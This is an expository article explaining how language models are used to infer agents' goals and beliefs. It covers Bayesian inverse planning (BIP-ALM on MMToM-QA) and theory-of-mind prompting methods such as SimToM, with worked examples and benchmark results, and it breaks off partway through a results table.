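# Inferring an agent's goals and beliefs from language-model likelihoods of its actions, and the limits of theory-of-mind prompting

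## Working out what someone wants and believes from what they do

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as goals and beliefs, to others. If someone walks into a kitchen and opens the fridge, anyone watching will guess that they want something to eat or drink and believe the fridge contains it. The watcher saw only the action, so either guess could be wrong.

Cognitive scientists have modelled guesses about what someone wants and believes as a probability calculation called inverse planning. It reverses ordinary planning, which goes from a goal and a belief to an action. Given an action, inverse planning finds the combination of goal and belief that would have made it most probable. Since 2024 researchers have used language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, to supply the probabilities. Others skip the calculation and ask the language model directly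 what the goal and belief are. In both approaches, the agent is the person, character or machine whose behaviour is observed, and the observer is the system that makes the inference.

### Bayes' rule for a goal

Leave beliefs aside for a moment. The observer starts with a list of hypotheses, here the goals that might explain what the agent does. Each hypothesis has a prior, its probability before the action. It also has an action likelihood, which is the probability of the observed action if that hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines the two:

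P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability of the goal once the observer has seen the action. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the posterior, the observer multiplies each goal's likelihood by its prior, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihoods come from a policy, which gives the probability of each possible action given the agent's goal and belief.

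Suppose an agent wants either milk or a book, with equal prior probability. It opens the fridge with probability 0.6 if it wants milk and 0.1 if it wants a book. Multiplying these likelihoods by the priors gives 0.30 and 0.05, so if the agent opens the fridge, the posterior probability that it wants milk is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86. The likelihood ratio, which is the action's likelihood under one hypothesis divided by its likelihood under the other, gives the same answer more quickly. Here the ratio is 6, so even prior odds become six to one in favor of milk.

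The agent then looks into the fridge, where milk is in plain view, and closes it without taking any. This action has probability 0.05 if the agent wants milk and 0.3 if it wants a book. The likelihood ratio is now one to six, which returns the odds to where they started.

Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters here, so 0.06 and 0.01 would give the same result as 0.6 and 0.1. This is convenient when the likelihoods come from a language model, because the probability of any particular sentence is tiny. In the example, opening the fridge and then closing it has a combined probability of 0.03 under either goal, so neither explains the behaviour well. Suppose we add a third goal with the same prior, orange juice, which this fridge lacks. If a juice-seeker would open the fridge with probability 0.6 and close it again with probability 0.8, juice gets about 0.89 of the posterior. Bayes' rule divides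 probability only among the hypotheses the observer has listed, so an observer who has left out the right one can still get a confident-looking answer.

### Why goals and beliefs come together

The juice explanation only works if the agent thought there was juice in the fridge, and the agent could have been wrong. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) retells the Sally-Anne story, which psychologists have long used to test whether children can reason about mistaken beliefs. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still thinks the ball is there. She has a false belief, one that does not match reality. A child who answers "the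 box" has confused Sally's knowledge with their own.

In the usual Sally-Anne test, the observer is told Sally's goal and has to predict her action, whereas in inverse planning the observer has to infer the goal from the action. Suppose the basket also contains Sally's scarf, and she comes back and walks to the basket. An observer who assumes that she knows where everything is will conclude that she wants the scarf, since the ball is now in the box. But she was out of the room when the ball was moved, so she could also want the ball and think it is still in the basket. If she does want the ball, her walk is strong evidence that she thinks it is there, but if she wants the scarf, the walk is no evidence about where she thinks the ball is. Each hypothesis therefore has to pair a goal with a belief, and the observer has to update the belief as the agent sees or misses events, which is called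 belief tracking.

Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. Sally's belief about the ball's location is first-order, Anne's belief about Sally's belief is second-order, and higher orders follow the same pattern.

The standard formal model for all this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or partially observable decision process for short. It has five main ingredients:

| Symbol | Ingredient | In the kitchen |
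|---|---|---|
| s | state: how the world really is | the fridge holds milk and no juice |
| o | observation: what the agent perceives of the state | a closed fridge door |
| b | belief: the probability the agent gives to each possible state | juice in the fridge, 0.8 |
| a | action | opening the fridge |
| g | goal | getting juice |

Several of the systems that use language models represent the state symbolically, as a set of discrete facts such as In(milk, fridge).

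At each time step t the agent gets an observation of the state, revises its belief, and picks an action that suits its goal and the revised belief. The action changes the state, and the cycle starts again. An observer who watches one turn of the cycle can work backwards with a longer version of Bayes' rule, close to the form that Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, use:

P(g, bₜ | sₜ, aₜ) ∝ Σ π(aₜ | g, bₜ) × P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, oₜ) × P(oₜ | sₜ) × P(bₜ₋₁) × P(g)

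The sum runs over the earlier beliefs the agent might have held and the observations it might have made. The last two factors are the priors for the goal and the earlier belief. P(oₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the agent observed oₜ in state sₜ. This factor accounts for Sally's absence, because while she is in the corridor she observes nothing about Anne or the box. P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, oₜ) describes how she updates her belief after an observation. The first factor, π, is the policy. For a longer stretch of behaviour, the observer multiplies in one policy factor for each action, so evidence about the goal accumulates.

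Zhang and colleagues handle second-order beliefs with an extension in which the "state" that one agent has beliefs about includes the other agent's goal and belief.

### The noisily rational agent

Everything in that formula depends on having a policy. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, derived theirs from an assumption that philosophers and psychologists had already made informally, that people pursue their goals by efficient means. Their agent moves about a grid and pays a small cost for every step until it reaches its goal, so its best course is the shortest path. It does not always take it. Its policy is

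P(action | goal, state) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

where the value is minus the total cost the agent can expect if it takes that action and plans well from there. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. Suppose one step leads to a total cost of 2 and the only alternative to a cost of 4. With β at 0.1 the agent takes the better step with probability 0.55, hardly more than a coin toss. With β at 1 the figure is 0.88, and with β at 3 it is above 0.99. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, but no mistake is impossible. This is what makes the inference workable, since under a perfectly rational policy a single wasted step would give the agent's true goal a likelihood of zero and rule it out for good.

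In the first of three experiments, sixteen people watched animated "aliens" cross a 17-by-9-square maze. At points along the way, they rated how likely each of three marked goals was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When an alien went round the wall instead of through the gap, people rated the goal straight through the gap as less likely, and so did the model. A version of the model in which the alien could change its goal along the way correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal.

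That 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a crude rule based only on the alien's latest move reached 0.96. The difference came from a small group of trials in which the last few steps were ambiguous but the earlier path was not. The fixed-goal version did best with β at 0.5 and the changing-goal version with β at 2, because a model that allows too few goals can explain detours only as noise.

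Baker and colleagues left beliefs out of the 2009 model. Their aliens could see the whole maze, so the aliens' beliefs always matched reality. This choice was partly practical, because optimal planning is computationally intractable for an agent that sees only part of its world. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended the model to the partially observable process, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gave the fullest test.

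In their main scenario, a hungry student chooses among three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but there are only two parking spots. From the office door the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. The student walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean. People who watch this judge that the student likes Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that the student expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. The favourite truck never appears in the scene, so any method that looks for the goal among the things the agent approached will miss it.

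Sixteen people rated desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios of this type. The table gives the correlation of their average ratings with four models:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Agent's beliefs always true | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from motion only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

When the model could not represent false beliefs, it predicted people's belief ratings badly, as expected, and their desire ratings less well too. This is the best support in these data for inferring the two together. The comparison with the cue-based model supports the full model less clearly. With ten weights fitted to the ratings, the cue-based model matched the full model on beliefs, although its predictions fell into two clusters, whereas people's answers were graded. In a second experiment, 176 participants could not see the food carts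 and had to infer each cart's location from the path of an agent who could. The full model reached 0.91 and the motion cues 0.61.

In these studies, a model succeeds if its inferences agree with those of human observers. The student is a triangle on a screen, so there is no true favourite truck to check the inferences against. Baker and colleagues also excluded five of their original 78 scenarios because no rational agent would have behaved that way, and they accept that people may overestimate how rational others are. If so, a model that reproduces human judgements would reproduce that error.

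### What planning costs

To calculate the value of one action, the observer has to work out what the agent would do at every later step until it reaches the goal, and has to repeat this for every hypothesis. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes this process for a toy kitchen in which a robot may help or hinder an animated cube of cheese. There are two possible goals for the cheese, three for the robot and five degrees of helpfulness, which makes 30 hypotheses. For each one, the program runs value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly updates its estimate of the value of every state of the kitchen until the estimates settle. The program has to finish these calculations before it can apply Bayes' rule.

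This is feasible in a small grid but soon becomes impractical in a real kitchen. Ten objects that could each be in any of twelve places make about 62 billion arrangements, and an agent who cannot see into the cupboards has to plan over beliefs, each a probability distribution over all those arrangements. Approximate methods help. Baker and colleagues used them for the food trucks, and the best solvers of the time could handle problems with millions of states. But someone must still write down, for each new setting, what actions are possible, how much effort they take and what they change. In 2009 Baker and colleagues sketched how the work of a restaurant's head chef would fit the scheme, with staff, burners and counter space all part of the state, but their experiments used only the maze. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which studies people looking for everyday objects at home,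 identifies the policy as the computational bottleneck.

An older way to avoid using a planner was to estimate the policy from a large record of what people had done, but this required such a record for every domain. A language model comes close to providing one. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text given the text so far, and multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. Someone can therefore describe a kitchen, a goal and a belief, then calculate the probability the model assigns to "she opens the fridge" as the continuation. This gives a score for the described action without any planning, but the score is not quite an action likelihood because it also depends on how the sentence is worded.

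### Scoring actions or asking for the answer

Researchers have used this resource in two ways. The first, used in Jin and colleagues' BIP-ALM, keeps Bayes' rule but replaces the planner with the language model. The model scores how likely the observed action is under each hypothesis, and Bayes' rule combines these scores with the priors to give each hypothesis a probability. The second is to give the model the story and ask what Sally thinks or wants. Researchers then work on improving the prompt, for instance by first removing the events that Sally did not witness. Direct prompting needs no list of hypotheses and no access to the model's probabilities, but no separate step shows which action counted as evidence for which belief or goal, so it is hard to trace the cause of a wrong answer.

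Much of the evidence about prompting comes from two sets of test stories. One is ToMi, published in 2019 by Matt Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel, who generated Sally-Anne stories from templates and added distracting sentences and changes of order. Gandhi and colleagues object that the stories are often unclear about what a character perceived and that they test memory as well as theory of mind.

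To build BigToM, an alternative theory-of-mind test, researchers had GPT-4 fill in 200 templates, each linking what a character wants, sees, believes and does, and assembled the results into 5,000 test items in 25 conditions. They can change what a character knows and keep the rest of the story fixed by including or leaving out single sentences, such as the one in which a barista named Noor sees a colleague swap her oat milk for almond milk.

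BigToM has both forward and backward questions, and the difference matters for the choice of method. Forward questions test whether a model can predict what a character believes or will do, given what she saw. Backward questions test whether it can infer her belief from her action. In one story, a pearl diver named Mei wants to collect an oyster. An octopus opens it, revealing that it is empty, and swims off. Mei then dives to collect the oyster. The story leaves out whether she saw the octopus, so her dive is the only evidence that she still expects a pearl.

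Gandhi and colleagues gave credit on a false-belief item only if the model also answered the matching true-belief version correctly. With no worked example in the prompt, the early-2023 version of GPT-4 passed 90 to 97 per cent of the time on forward questions about belief. On backward questions it passed 40 per cent of the time. People also found the backward questions harder, answering 82 per cent of the true-belief versions and 72 per cent of the false-belief ones correctly. This is partly because the questions are ambiguous, since Mei might have seen the octopus and dived anyway. Even so, the gap in GPT-4's scores suggests using the language model to predict actions from mental states and another method to infer mental states from actions.

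Those results are for a model that is now more than three years old, but doubts about direct prompting remain with later models. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding correct answers), reached high accuracy on theory-of-mind tests while their written reasoning became short and not very meaningful. A high score can evidently come from regularities in how the test stories are built.

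*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with counterparts that do not. The reasoning models generally did no better. On the ToMATO test, the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.648 and the plain version 0.705, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did worse when made to reason for longer. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, did help the plain models. On HiToM, a test of higher-order beliefs, the scores of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 rose dramatically when the experimenters removed the multiple-choice options, so at least some of the errors came from the question format rather than from losing track of who believed what.

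## Scoring household actions with a language model (BIP-ALM)

BIP-ALM, short for Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models, infers what a person is looking for at home, or where they think it is. Jin and colleagues built it alongside MMToM-QA, a test of 600 questions about 134 videos from a household simulator. Each question comes with a video clip, a written description of the apartment and the person's actions, and two possible answers. One question is whether Elizabeth, who wants a water glass and is about to open the microwave, thinks there is a glass inside. Another is whether Karen, who has just opened and closed an oven, is looking for a salmon or a plate.

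The system first converts the video and text into symbolic facts. It uses these facts to estimate what the person believed at each step. A language model, used instead of the planner, then scores the person's actions under each of the two answers.

### From video and text to facts

GPT-4 separates the text into a description of the apartment, the actions and the question, then rewrites each part in a fixed format, following examples in the prompt. "The fridge contains an apple" becomes In(apple, fridge), and a sentence about someone making her way to the kitchen becomes "walk towards kitchen". GPT-4 also extracts the two hypotheses from the question. The goal is always an object, and a belief is a statement about where that object is, or its negation.

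Parsing these descriptions is easier than parsing a human-written story. Jin and colleagues put facts from the simulator into simple templates and had GPT-4 improve the wording, so the parser, which is also GPT-4, mostly has to undo that rewording.

For the video, the system starts from an instance segmentation map of each frame, which labels every pixel with the object it belongs to. It uses depth and camera data to place the pixels in three dimensions and fits a box around each object. From the boxes and the person's pose, it builds a scene graph, a network that records which things are inside or close to others and which containers are open. It then converts the graph into facts like those from the text.

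In their experiments, Jin and colleagues took the segmentation maps and poses directly from the simulator. The system therefore had perfect information about objects and body positions in the video tests, so the results don't show how much accuracy it would lose with a real vision model.

The next stage merges the two sets of facts into one initial state. If the video and the text conflict, the system keeps the fact from the text, on the grounds that vision is noisier. It matches the actions in the text to those in the video and cuts the video into one interval per action. Each interval is a time step, and facts carry over to the next step unless a new frame changes them.

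Video and text each supply facts that the other lacks. In one clip, the video shows a person close to a microwave but not what is in it, while the text gives the cupcake's location (in the microwave) but not the person's. Suppose she wants the cupcake. Given only the facts from the video, the language model predicts that she will search somewhere such as a cabinet. Given only the text, it predicts that she will walk to the microwave. Given both, it predicts that she will open the microwave, which is what she does next.

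Two of the failures that Jin and colleagues report begin at this stage. With only the video, the system cannot fill in what the camera missed, and its best accuracy falls from 76.7 to 61.2 per cent. The facts also omit most of the geometry. Someone walking to a nearby cabinet may also be on her way to a dishwasher further along. Judging that requires her path and the direction she is facing, but the facts list only what is inside or near what.

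### Estimating what the person knew

At the start of each clip, the system treats the simulated person as considering every possible location of an object equally likely. At each step, it works out which facts she can observe. She can see everything in the room she is in except the contents of closed containers. If she opens the fridge and finds no salmon, the system removes the fridge from the list of places where she might expect salmon. The locations left on the list are the system's estimate of where she believes the salmon could be.

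Each object has its own list, independent of the others, which keeps the calculation small. For ten objects and twelve places, the lists have 120 entries in all, instead of one for each of the 62 billion joint arrangements. But because the lists are independent, the system cannot represent beliefs that connect two objects, such as the belief that the wine glasses are wherever the wine is.

The list also omits probabilities. It records a cabinet where the person strongly expects to find a plate the same way as a sofa where she thinks a plate just might be. Many people would look for salmon in the fridge before the dishwasher, but the belief doesn't represent that expectation, so any such preference has to come from the language model's general knowledge of kitchens.

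Each MMToM-QA video shows only one person, so nobody moves an object without her knowledge, as Anne does in the Sally-Anne test. A false belief in MMToM-QA is a wrong guess about a place the person has not checked. The system has to rule out the places she has seen, but it never has to preserve a belief that an unseen change has made outdated.

### Comparing two hypotheses

Suppose the first answer to a question corresponds to goal g₁ and current belief b₁, and the second to g₂ and b₂. BIP-ALM compares them with this ratio:

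P(g₁, b₁ | s, a) / P(g₂, b₂ | s, a) =

[π(aₜ | g₁, b₁) / π(aₜ | g₂, b₂)] × [P(b₁ | b̂ₜ₋₁, sₜ) / P(b₂ | b̂ₜ₋₁, sₜ)] × ∏ₖ [π(aₖ | g₁, b̂ₖ) / π(aₖ | g₂, b̂ₖ)]

On the left, s and a stand for all states and actions up to the current step t. The symbol b̂ₖ is the system's estimate of the person's belief at an earlier step k, and the product ∏ runs over all earlier steps. If the ratio is above 1, the system chooses the first answer.

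The first bracket compares how likely the latest action is under each hypothesis. The second compares how plausible the two current beliefs are, given what the person believed one step earlier and what she can observe now. If Elizabeth has just looked through a cabinet and found no glass, the hypothesis that she still expects one there should score low in this bracket. The last bracket covers all the earlier actions. A question specifies only a current belief, so the system has to use its own estimates of past beliefs.

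Earlier actions matter much more in questions about goals than in questions about beliefs. A belief question stipulates the person's goal, so both answers share that goal, along with the estimated past beliefs. Every term in the product is therefore 1, and her earlier actions can affect the answer only through the list of places they have left her with. When the question is about her goal, each cabinet she opened or ignored contributes its own ratio.

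The formula assumes that the world is deterministic. An action in a given state always has the same result, so there is no term for chance. The formula also assumes that the initial belief is uniform, so it cancels. There is no ratio of priors for the two goals, which makes them equally likely before the person acts. That suits a test with balanced questions, but in a real home people want some objects far more often than others.

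In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) use the same comparison in a later system but write it in logarithms. They can then add the log ratios for each step instead of multiplying the ratios, so each action moves a running total towards one hypothesis or the other.

BIP-ALM cannot answer an open question such as "What is she looking for?" because the ratio compares two answers that the question supplies. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this as a limitation, and also notes that MMToM-QA covers only searches for household objects. In the paper on AutoToM, Zhang and colleagues point out that BIP-ALM's variables are also fixed by hand. They report that it scores 33.9 per cent on a test that asks three-option questions about two people.

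### The language model as policy

All the policy terms in the ratio come from a language model. For each step and each hypothesis, the system fills in a prompt with four lines. The example below uses a shortened, invented list of places:

| Line | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| goal | the object in the hypothesis | water glass |
| state | the facts about the apartment at this step | In(plate, microwave), In(cupcake, microwave) |
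| belief | the places where the person suspects the object could be | microwave, fridge, second cabinet |
| action | blank, for the model to complete | |

The system calculates the probability that the model assigns to the action the person performed, such as "open microwave", as the completion of the last line. The model does not write an action itself.

Each score replaces a search through everything the person might do next. A typical video contains about 36 actions, so comparing two goals across the whole video takes at most 72 scores. Planning is still needed for training, because the model learns from a planner's choices, but the observer does not have to repeat it for every question.

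In the formula, the person's choice depends on her goal and her belief, but the prompt also gives the model the true state, including the contents of containers she has never opened. The model's scores can therefore depend on facts she does not know. This seems to happen in the cupcake example, where the text alone leads the model to predict a walk to the microwave because the cupcake is there. Such a leak would make true beliefs easier to infer than false ones. BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 does answer 88 per cent of the short-term questions about true beliefs correctly and only 68 per cent of those about false ones, though the leak may not be the only reason.

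### Representing "she does not think it is there"

The belief line lists places where the object might be and has no entry for places where it is not, so Jin and colleagues express a negative belief by omission. To score the hypothesis that Elizabeth does not think there is a glass in the microwave, the system removes "microwave" from the list and calculates the probability that she opens the microwave.

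BIP-ALM compares deleting "microwave" from the list with deleting another place, such as "fridge". The two lists are then the same length, but only the second includes the microwave. Comparing against the complete list would also change the number of places to search, and having fewer places could make each remaining one more likely, whatever the person believes about the microwave.

Suppose a person has four places left to search: the microwave, the fridge, a cabinet and the dishwasher. She is about to open the microwave. The model gives this action a probability of 0.10 when the microwave is missing from the list, and 0.19, 0.18 and 0.17 when the fridge, the cabinet and the dishwasher are missing, respectively. The action is least likely without the microwave, so the system infers that she thinks the object could be there.

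The rule requires that deleting the microwave from the list give the lowest score. An apartment in the test has about 16 containers and surfaces on average, so early in a search there may be a dozen or more competing deletions. If a quirk of wording gives even one of them a lower score, the system gives the opposite answer. The list also can't express the claim that Elizabeth thinks there is a glass in the microwave, only the weaker claim that the microwave is one of the places where she thinks a glass could be.

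### How much one action reveals

In Elizabeth's case, the microwave contains two cupcakes and a plate but no water glass. The fine-tuned LLaMA 2 model assigns a likelihood to her opening it that is 1.82 times as high if she thinks there is a glass inside as if she doesn't. With equal priors, the probability that she thinks so is 1.82 / 2.82, or about 0.65, so the system correctly concludes that she has a false belief. When asked the question directly, GPT-4 chose the answer that matched the microwave's real contents.

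Karen's oven contains a cupcake and a plate. She opens it, then closes it without taking anything. The system multiplies the ratios for the two actions and gets 1.32 in favour of salmon over the plate. Salmon is the correct answer, but its probability is only about 0.57.

The two steps favor different goals. Jin and colleagues explain that the model at first considers Karen more likely to open the oven if she wants a plate, because there is a plate in it. Unless she had looked inside earlier, she could not have known that, so the model is using a fact that should be hidden from her. The second step has to outweigh this error, since Karen would take the plate in front of her if she wanted one, but it makes sense to close the oven and look elsewhere if she wants salmon.

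Under a planning model, the second step, closing the oven, would be much stronger evidence. Suppose closing the oven adds two steps for a plate-seeker, closing it and reopening it, and picking up the plate wastes two steps for a salmon-seeker. Under the noisily rational policy of Baker and colleagues with β at 1, each takes the better of these two actions with probability 0.88. Closing the oven is then about seven times as likely for the salmon-seeker as for the plate-seeker. Unless the opening step pointed very strongly to the plate, the same action counted for much less under the language model.

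Observations like these are therefore weak evidence on their own. If the priors were two to one against the correct answer, its probability would fall to 0.48 for Elizabeth and 0.40 for Karen, and the system would get both questions wrong. To reach a probability of 0.95 from equal priors, it would need five independent pieces of evidence as strong as Elizabeth's action, or eleven as strong as Karen's pair. A long search can supply that many when the question is about a goal, but when it is about a belief, the earlier actions cancel out, so the answer may depend on a single modest likelihood ratio.

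MMToM-QA does not test whether these ratios are the right size, because a system gets the same credit for a ratio of 1.01 as for a ratio of 100, provided it favours the correct answer. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the action likelihoods are sometimes inaccurate and attribute this to occasional planning failures in the language models. The difference between 0.57 and 0.88 could matter a good deal for a household robot deciding whether to fetch Karen a plate.

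### Training on a simulated household

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and LLaMA 2 (7 billion). They generated 1,000 more videos in the simulator, for which they knew the true state, goal, belief and action at every step, and turned these into 20,000 training examples. Each example has the same four lines as the prompt, with the correct action filled in. The models never trained on the test's questions or answers. They learned to predict what a person with a given goal and belief does next, and BIP-ALM uses Bayes' rule to infer goals and beliefs from those predictions.

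The training used low-rank adapters, which add a small number of new parameters to a model and leave the original ones unchanged. It went through the examples five times and took about 20 hours on one graphics processor.

To measure the effect, Jin and colleagues ran the same pipeline with and without fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50:

| Input | GPT-J, original | GPT-J, fine-tuned | LLaMA 2, original | LLaMA 2, fine-tuned |
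|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video and text | 65.3 | 75.3 | 59.7 | 76.7 |
| Text only | 61.0 | 71.7 | 60.5 | 70.5 |
| Video only | 54.2 | 59.7 | 52.7 | 61.2 |

People who had both the video and the text scored 93.0 per cent, well above either model.

The text-only results show roughly how much each part of the method contributes. When GPT-J read the text and answered the questions directly, it scored 50.7 per cent, no better than guessing. Using it only to score actions, without fine-tuning, raised this to 61.0, and fine-tuning added almost eleven points more. For LLaMA 2, the corresponding scores were 50.3, 60.5 and 70.5. The first increase cannot be credited to Bayes' rule alone, because GPT-4 has already turned the text into facts in the full system, whereas the models that answered directly had to read several paragraphs of prose.

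The second increase may come at least partly just from learning the planner's typical behavior, which would give a model an advantage over models that had never encountered it. The same kind of planner controls the simulated person in both the training and test videos. It also helped determine the answer key, since the wrong option in each question is a hypothesis that a planner-based observer had ruled out.

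Jin and colleagues therefore made a second test from the behaviour of real people. Three participants who had never used the system controlled the simulated person in two apartments that did not appear in the training videos. On 120 questions about 40 videos of these participants' searches, the fine-tuned GPT-J version scored 76.6 per cent and the LLaMA 2 version 77.0, about the same as on the main test. The models evidently learned something that also applies to human searches, at least when people look for assigned objects in the same simulated world.

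### Would a larger model do better?

GPT-J and LLaMA 2 were small even in 2024, so a natural next step was to replace them. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists a version of BIP-ALM that uses GPT-4o, a much more capable OpenAI model. It scores 56.17 per cent on MMToM-QA, with 64.33 per cent on belief questions and 48.00 per cent on goal questions. That is higher than the 44.00 per cent GPT-4o scores when answering directly, but about 20 points lower than the score of the fine-tuned LLaMA 2 version.

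This comparison alone does not show that task training matters more than size. GPT-J without fine-tuning scored 65.3 per cent in the original experiments, nine points more than GPT-4o. Neither model was trained on the task, so a lack of training cannot explain the difference.

How the probabilities were obtained may be part of the explanation. BIP-ALM needs the probability of a phrase the researcher supplies. OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o gives probabilities only for the text the model writes and a few alternatives, so a GPT-4o version must get its scores another way, perhaps by asking whether an action is likely. Liao and colleagues do not describe how this version worked, and they took their baseline results from earlier papers unless they stated otherwise. The earlier record is also confusing, because Zhang and colleagues say in the first version of the AutoToM paper that the methods they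 compare use GPT-4o, but their figure for BIP-ALM, 76.70, is the original result with fine-tuned LLaMA 2.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They used the same Bayesian scoring with open models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, whose probabilities are directly available, and varied size and training separately. Their scores, in per cent, are:

| Size (parameters) | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered by a fine-tuned 8B model |
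|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 65.2 | 75.7 | |
| 70 billion | 66.6 | 71.9 | 79.4 |
| 405 billion | 69.4 | | 81.3 |

These averages give the seven question types equal weight. Jin and colleagues instead give equal weight to beliefs and goals, which would raise these figures by up to about two points.

Fine-tuning the smallest model added more than ten points, while using a model 50 times larger without fine-tuning added about four. In the previous generation, Llama 3, the 70-billion-parameter model scored four points lower than the 8-billion-parameter one when neither was fine-tuned. Without fine-tuning, the effect of size is small and not entirely consistent, although Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues describe a positive correlation between size and performance.

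Nearly all of the difference between the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and the largest model without fine-tuning, which has 405 billion parameters, comes from one type of question, in which someone opens a container, closes it and takes nothing. On these questions, the models without fine-tuning chose the right goal only 23, 16 and 21 per cent of the time, in order of increasing size, which is far worse than guessing. On the other six types, the 405-billion model averages 77.4 per cent and the fine-tuned model 77.9.

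Karen's two steps suggest how a model could do worse than chance. If the true state leaks into the first step, opening the oven counts as evidence that she wants whatever is inside. If the model then finds closing the oven about equally likely under either goal, the first step determines the answer, which is wrong almost every time. Fine-tuning on 20,000 examples raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these questions to 63 per cent. Much of that gain seems to have come from learning one rule, that people take what they are looking for when they find it.

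The same questions explain why, in the middle row, the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model does worse than the fine-tuned 8-billion one. It scored only 29 per cent on questions like Karen's but averaged 79 on the rest. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues attribute its instability to the difficulty of finding good training settings for a large model. That is plausible, because a fine-tuned 70-billion model from a later release, Llama 3.3, scored 67 per cent on questions like Karen's and about 80 overall. Training settings can change the results by several points even in small models. In this study the fine-tuned LLaMA 2 scored 72.7 per cent, compared with about 76 for Jin and colleagues' version when averaged in the same way.

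The last column of the table shows a way to combine a large model's general knowledge with a small model's training. For every possible action, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues multiply the large model's probability by a correction from two copies of the small model, one fine-tuned and one not:

P(action) ∝ P_large(action) × P_small, fine-tuned(action) / P_small, original(action)

Suppose a person who wants a plate has just opened an oven with a plate in it. The large model gives closing the oven a probability of 0.6 and taking the plate 0.4. The original small model gives each action 0.5, and after fine-tuning it gives closing 0.1 and taking 0.9. Dividing the fine-tuned probabilities by the original ones gives corrections of 0.2 and 1.8. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these corrections gives 0.12 and 0.72. After division by their sum, closing has a probability of about 0.14 and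 taking the plate 0.86. If fine-tuning doesn't change the small model's probability for an action, the correction is 1 and the product equals the large model's probability.

With this correction, the 405-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Karen's type of question rose from 21 to about 76 per cent, which accounts for about two-thirds of its overall gain. The correction also worked outside the apartments that supplied the training data. The steered model scored between 79.7 and 80.5 per cent on versions of the test that took place in Andersen's fairy tales, ancient Egypt, outer space, the Wild West and a medieval castle.

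## Filtering the story to what a character knows (SimToM)

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces SimToM, a two-prompt method for questions like those in the Sally-Anne test. The model first removes from the story whatever the character being asked about doesn't know, then answers from what is left. Unlike BIP-ALM, SimToM needs no symbolic facts, probabilities or extra training.

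Their example is set in a coffee shop. A woman fills a cup with steamed whole milk. While she isn't looking, a man replaces it with oat milk. She adds cinnamon, which he doesn't see, and then both see the customer get the drink. The table shows the two prompts in short form:

| Step | What the model reads | Question in the prompt | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perspective-taking | the whole story | Which events does the woman know about? | She pours whole milk and adds cinnamon, and the customer gets the drink |
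| 2. Question-answering | only the output of step 1 | Which latte does the woman believe the customer got? | whole milk with cinnamon |

A model that reads the whole story often answers "oat milk with cinnamon", which is what the customer really got. That mistake is hard to make in step 2, because the text no longer mentions oat milk.

The idea comes from simulation theory, an account of how people understand each other that the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced in separate articles in 1986. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), a chess player predicts her opponent's move by pretending to have the opponent's beliefs and goals, deciding what she would do, and attributing that decision to the opponent. The rival account, theory-theory, holds that people rely on tacit knowledge of how minds work. Wilf and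 colleagues suspected that language models fail because they try to take the character's perspective and answer the question in a single pass, so SimToM uses a separate prompt for each task.

The prompts in the experiments are longer than the short forms above. For ToMi, the first prompt includes three rules: characters know about everything they do, they know about everything that happens in the room they are in, and after they leave they know nothing more of what happens there unless they return. These rules are a small theory of perception, so the method also draws partly on theory-theory. For BigToM, the model checks whether the last sentence says that the character noticed the change. If it does, the model repeats the whole story. Otherwise, it keeps only the part before the change. This suits BigToM's template, but in the coffee shop example it would delete the cinnamon along with the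 oat milk.

### Results from 2023

Wilf and colleagues used 1,000 questions from ToMi and 800 from BigToM, each with two possible answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the two OpenAI models they tested:

| Model and prompt | ToMi, false belief | ToMi, true belief | BigToM, false belief | BigToM, true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct answer | 67.25 | 54.25 | 41.0 | 91.75 |
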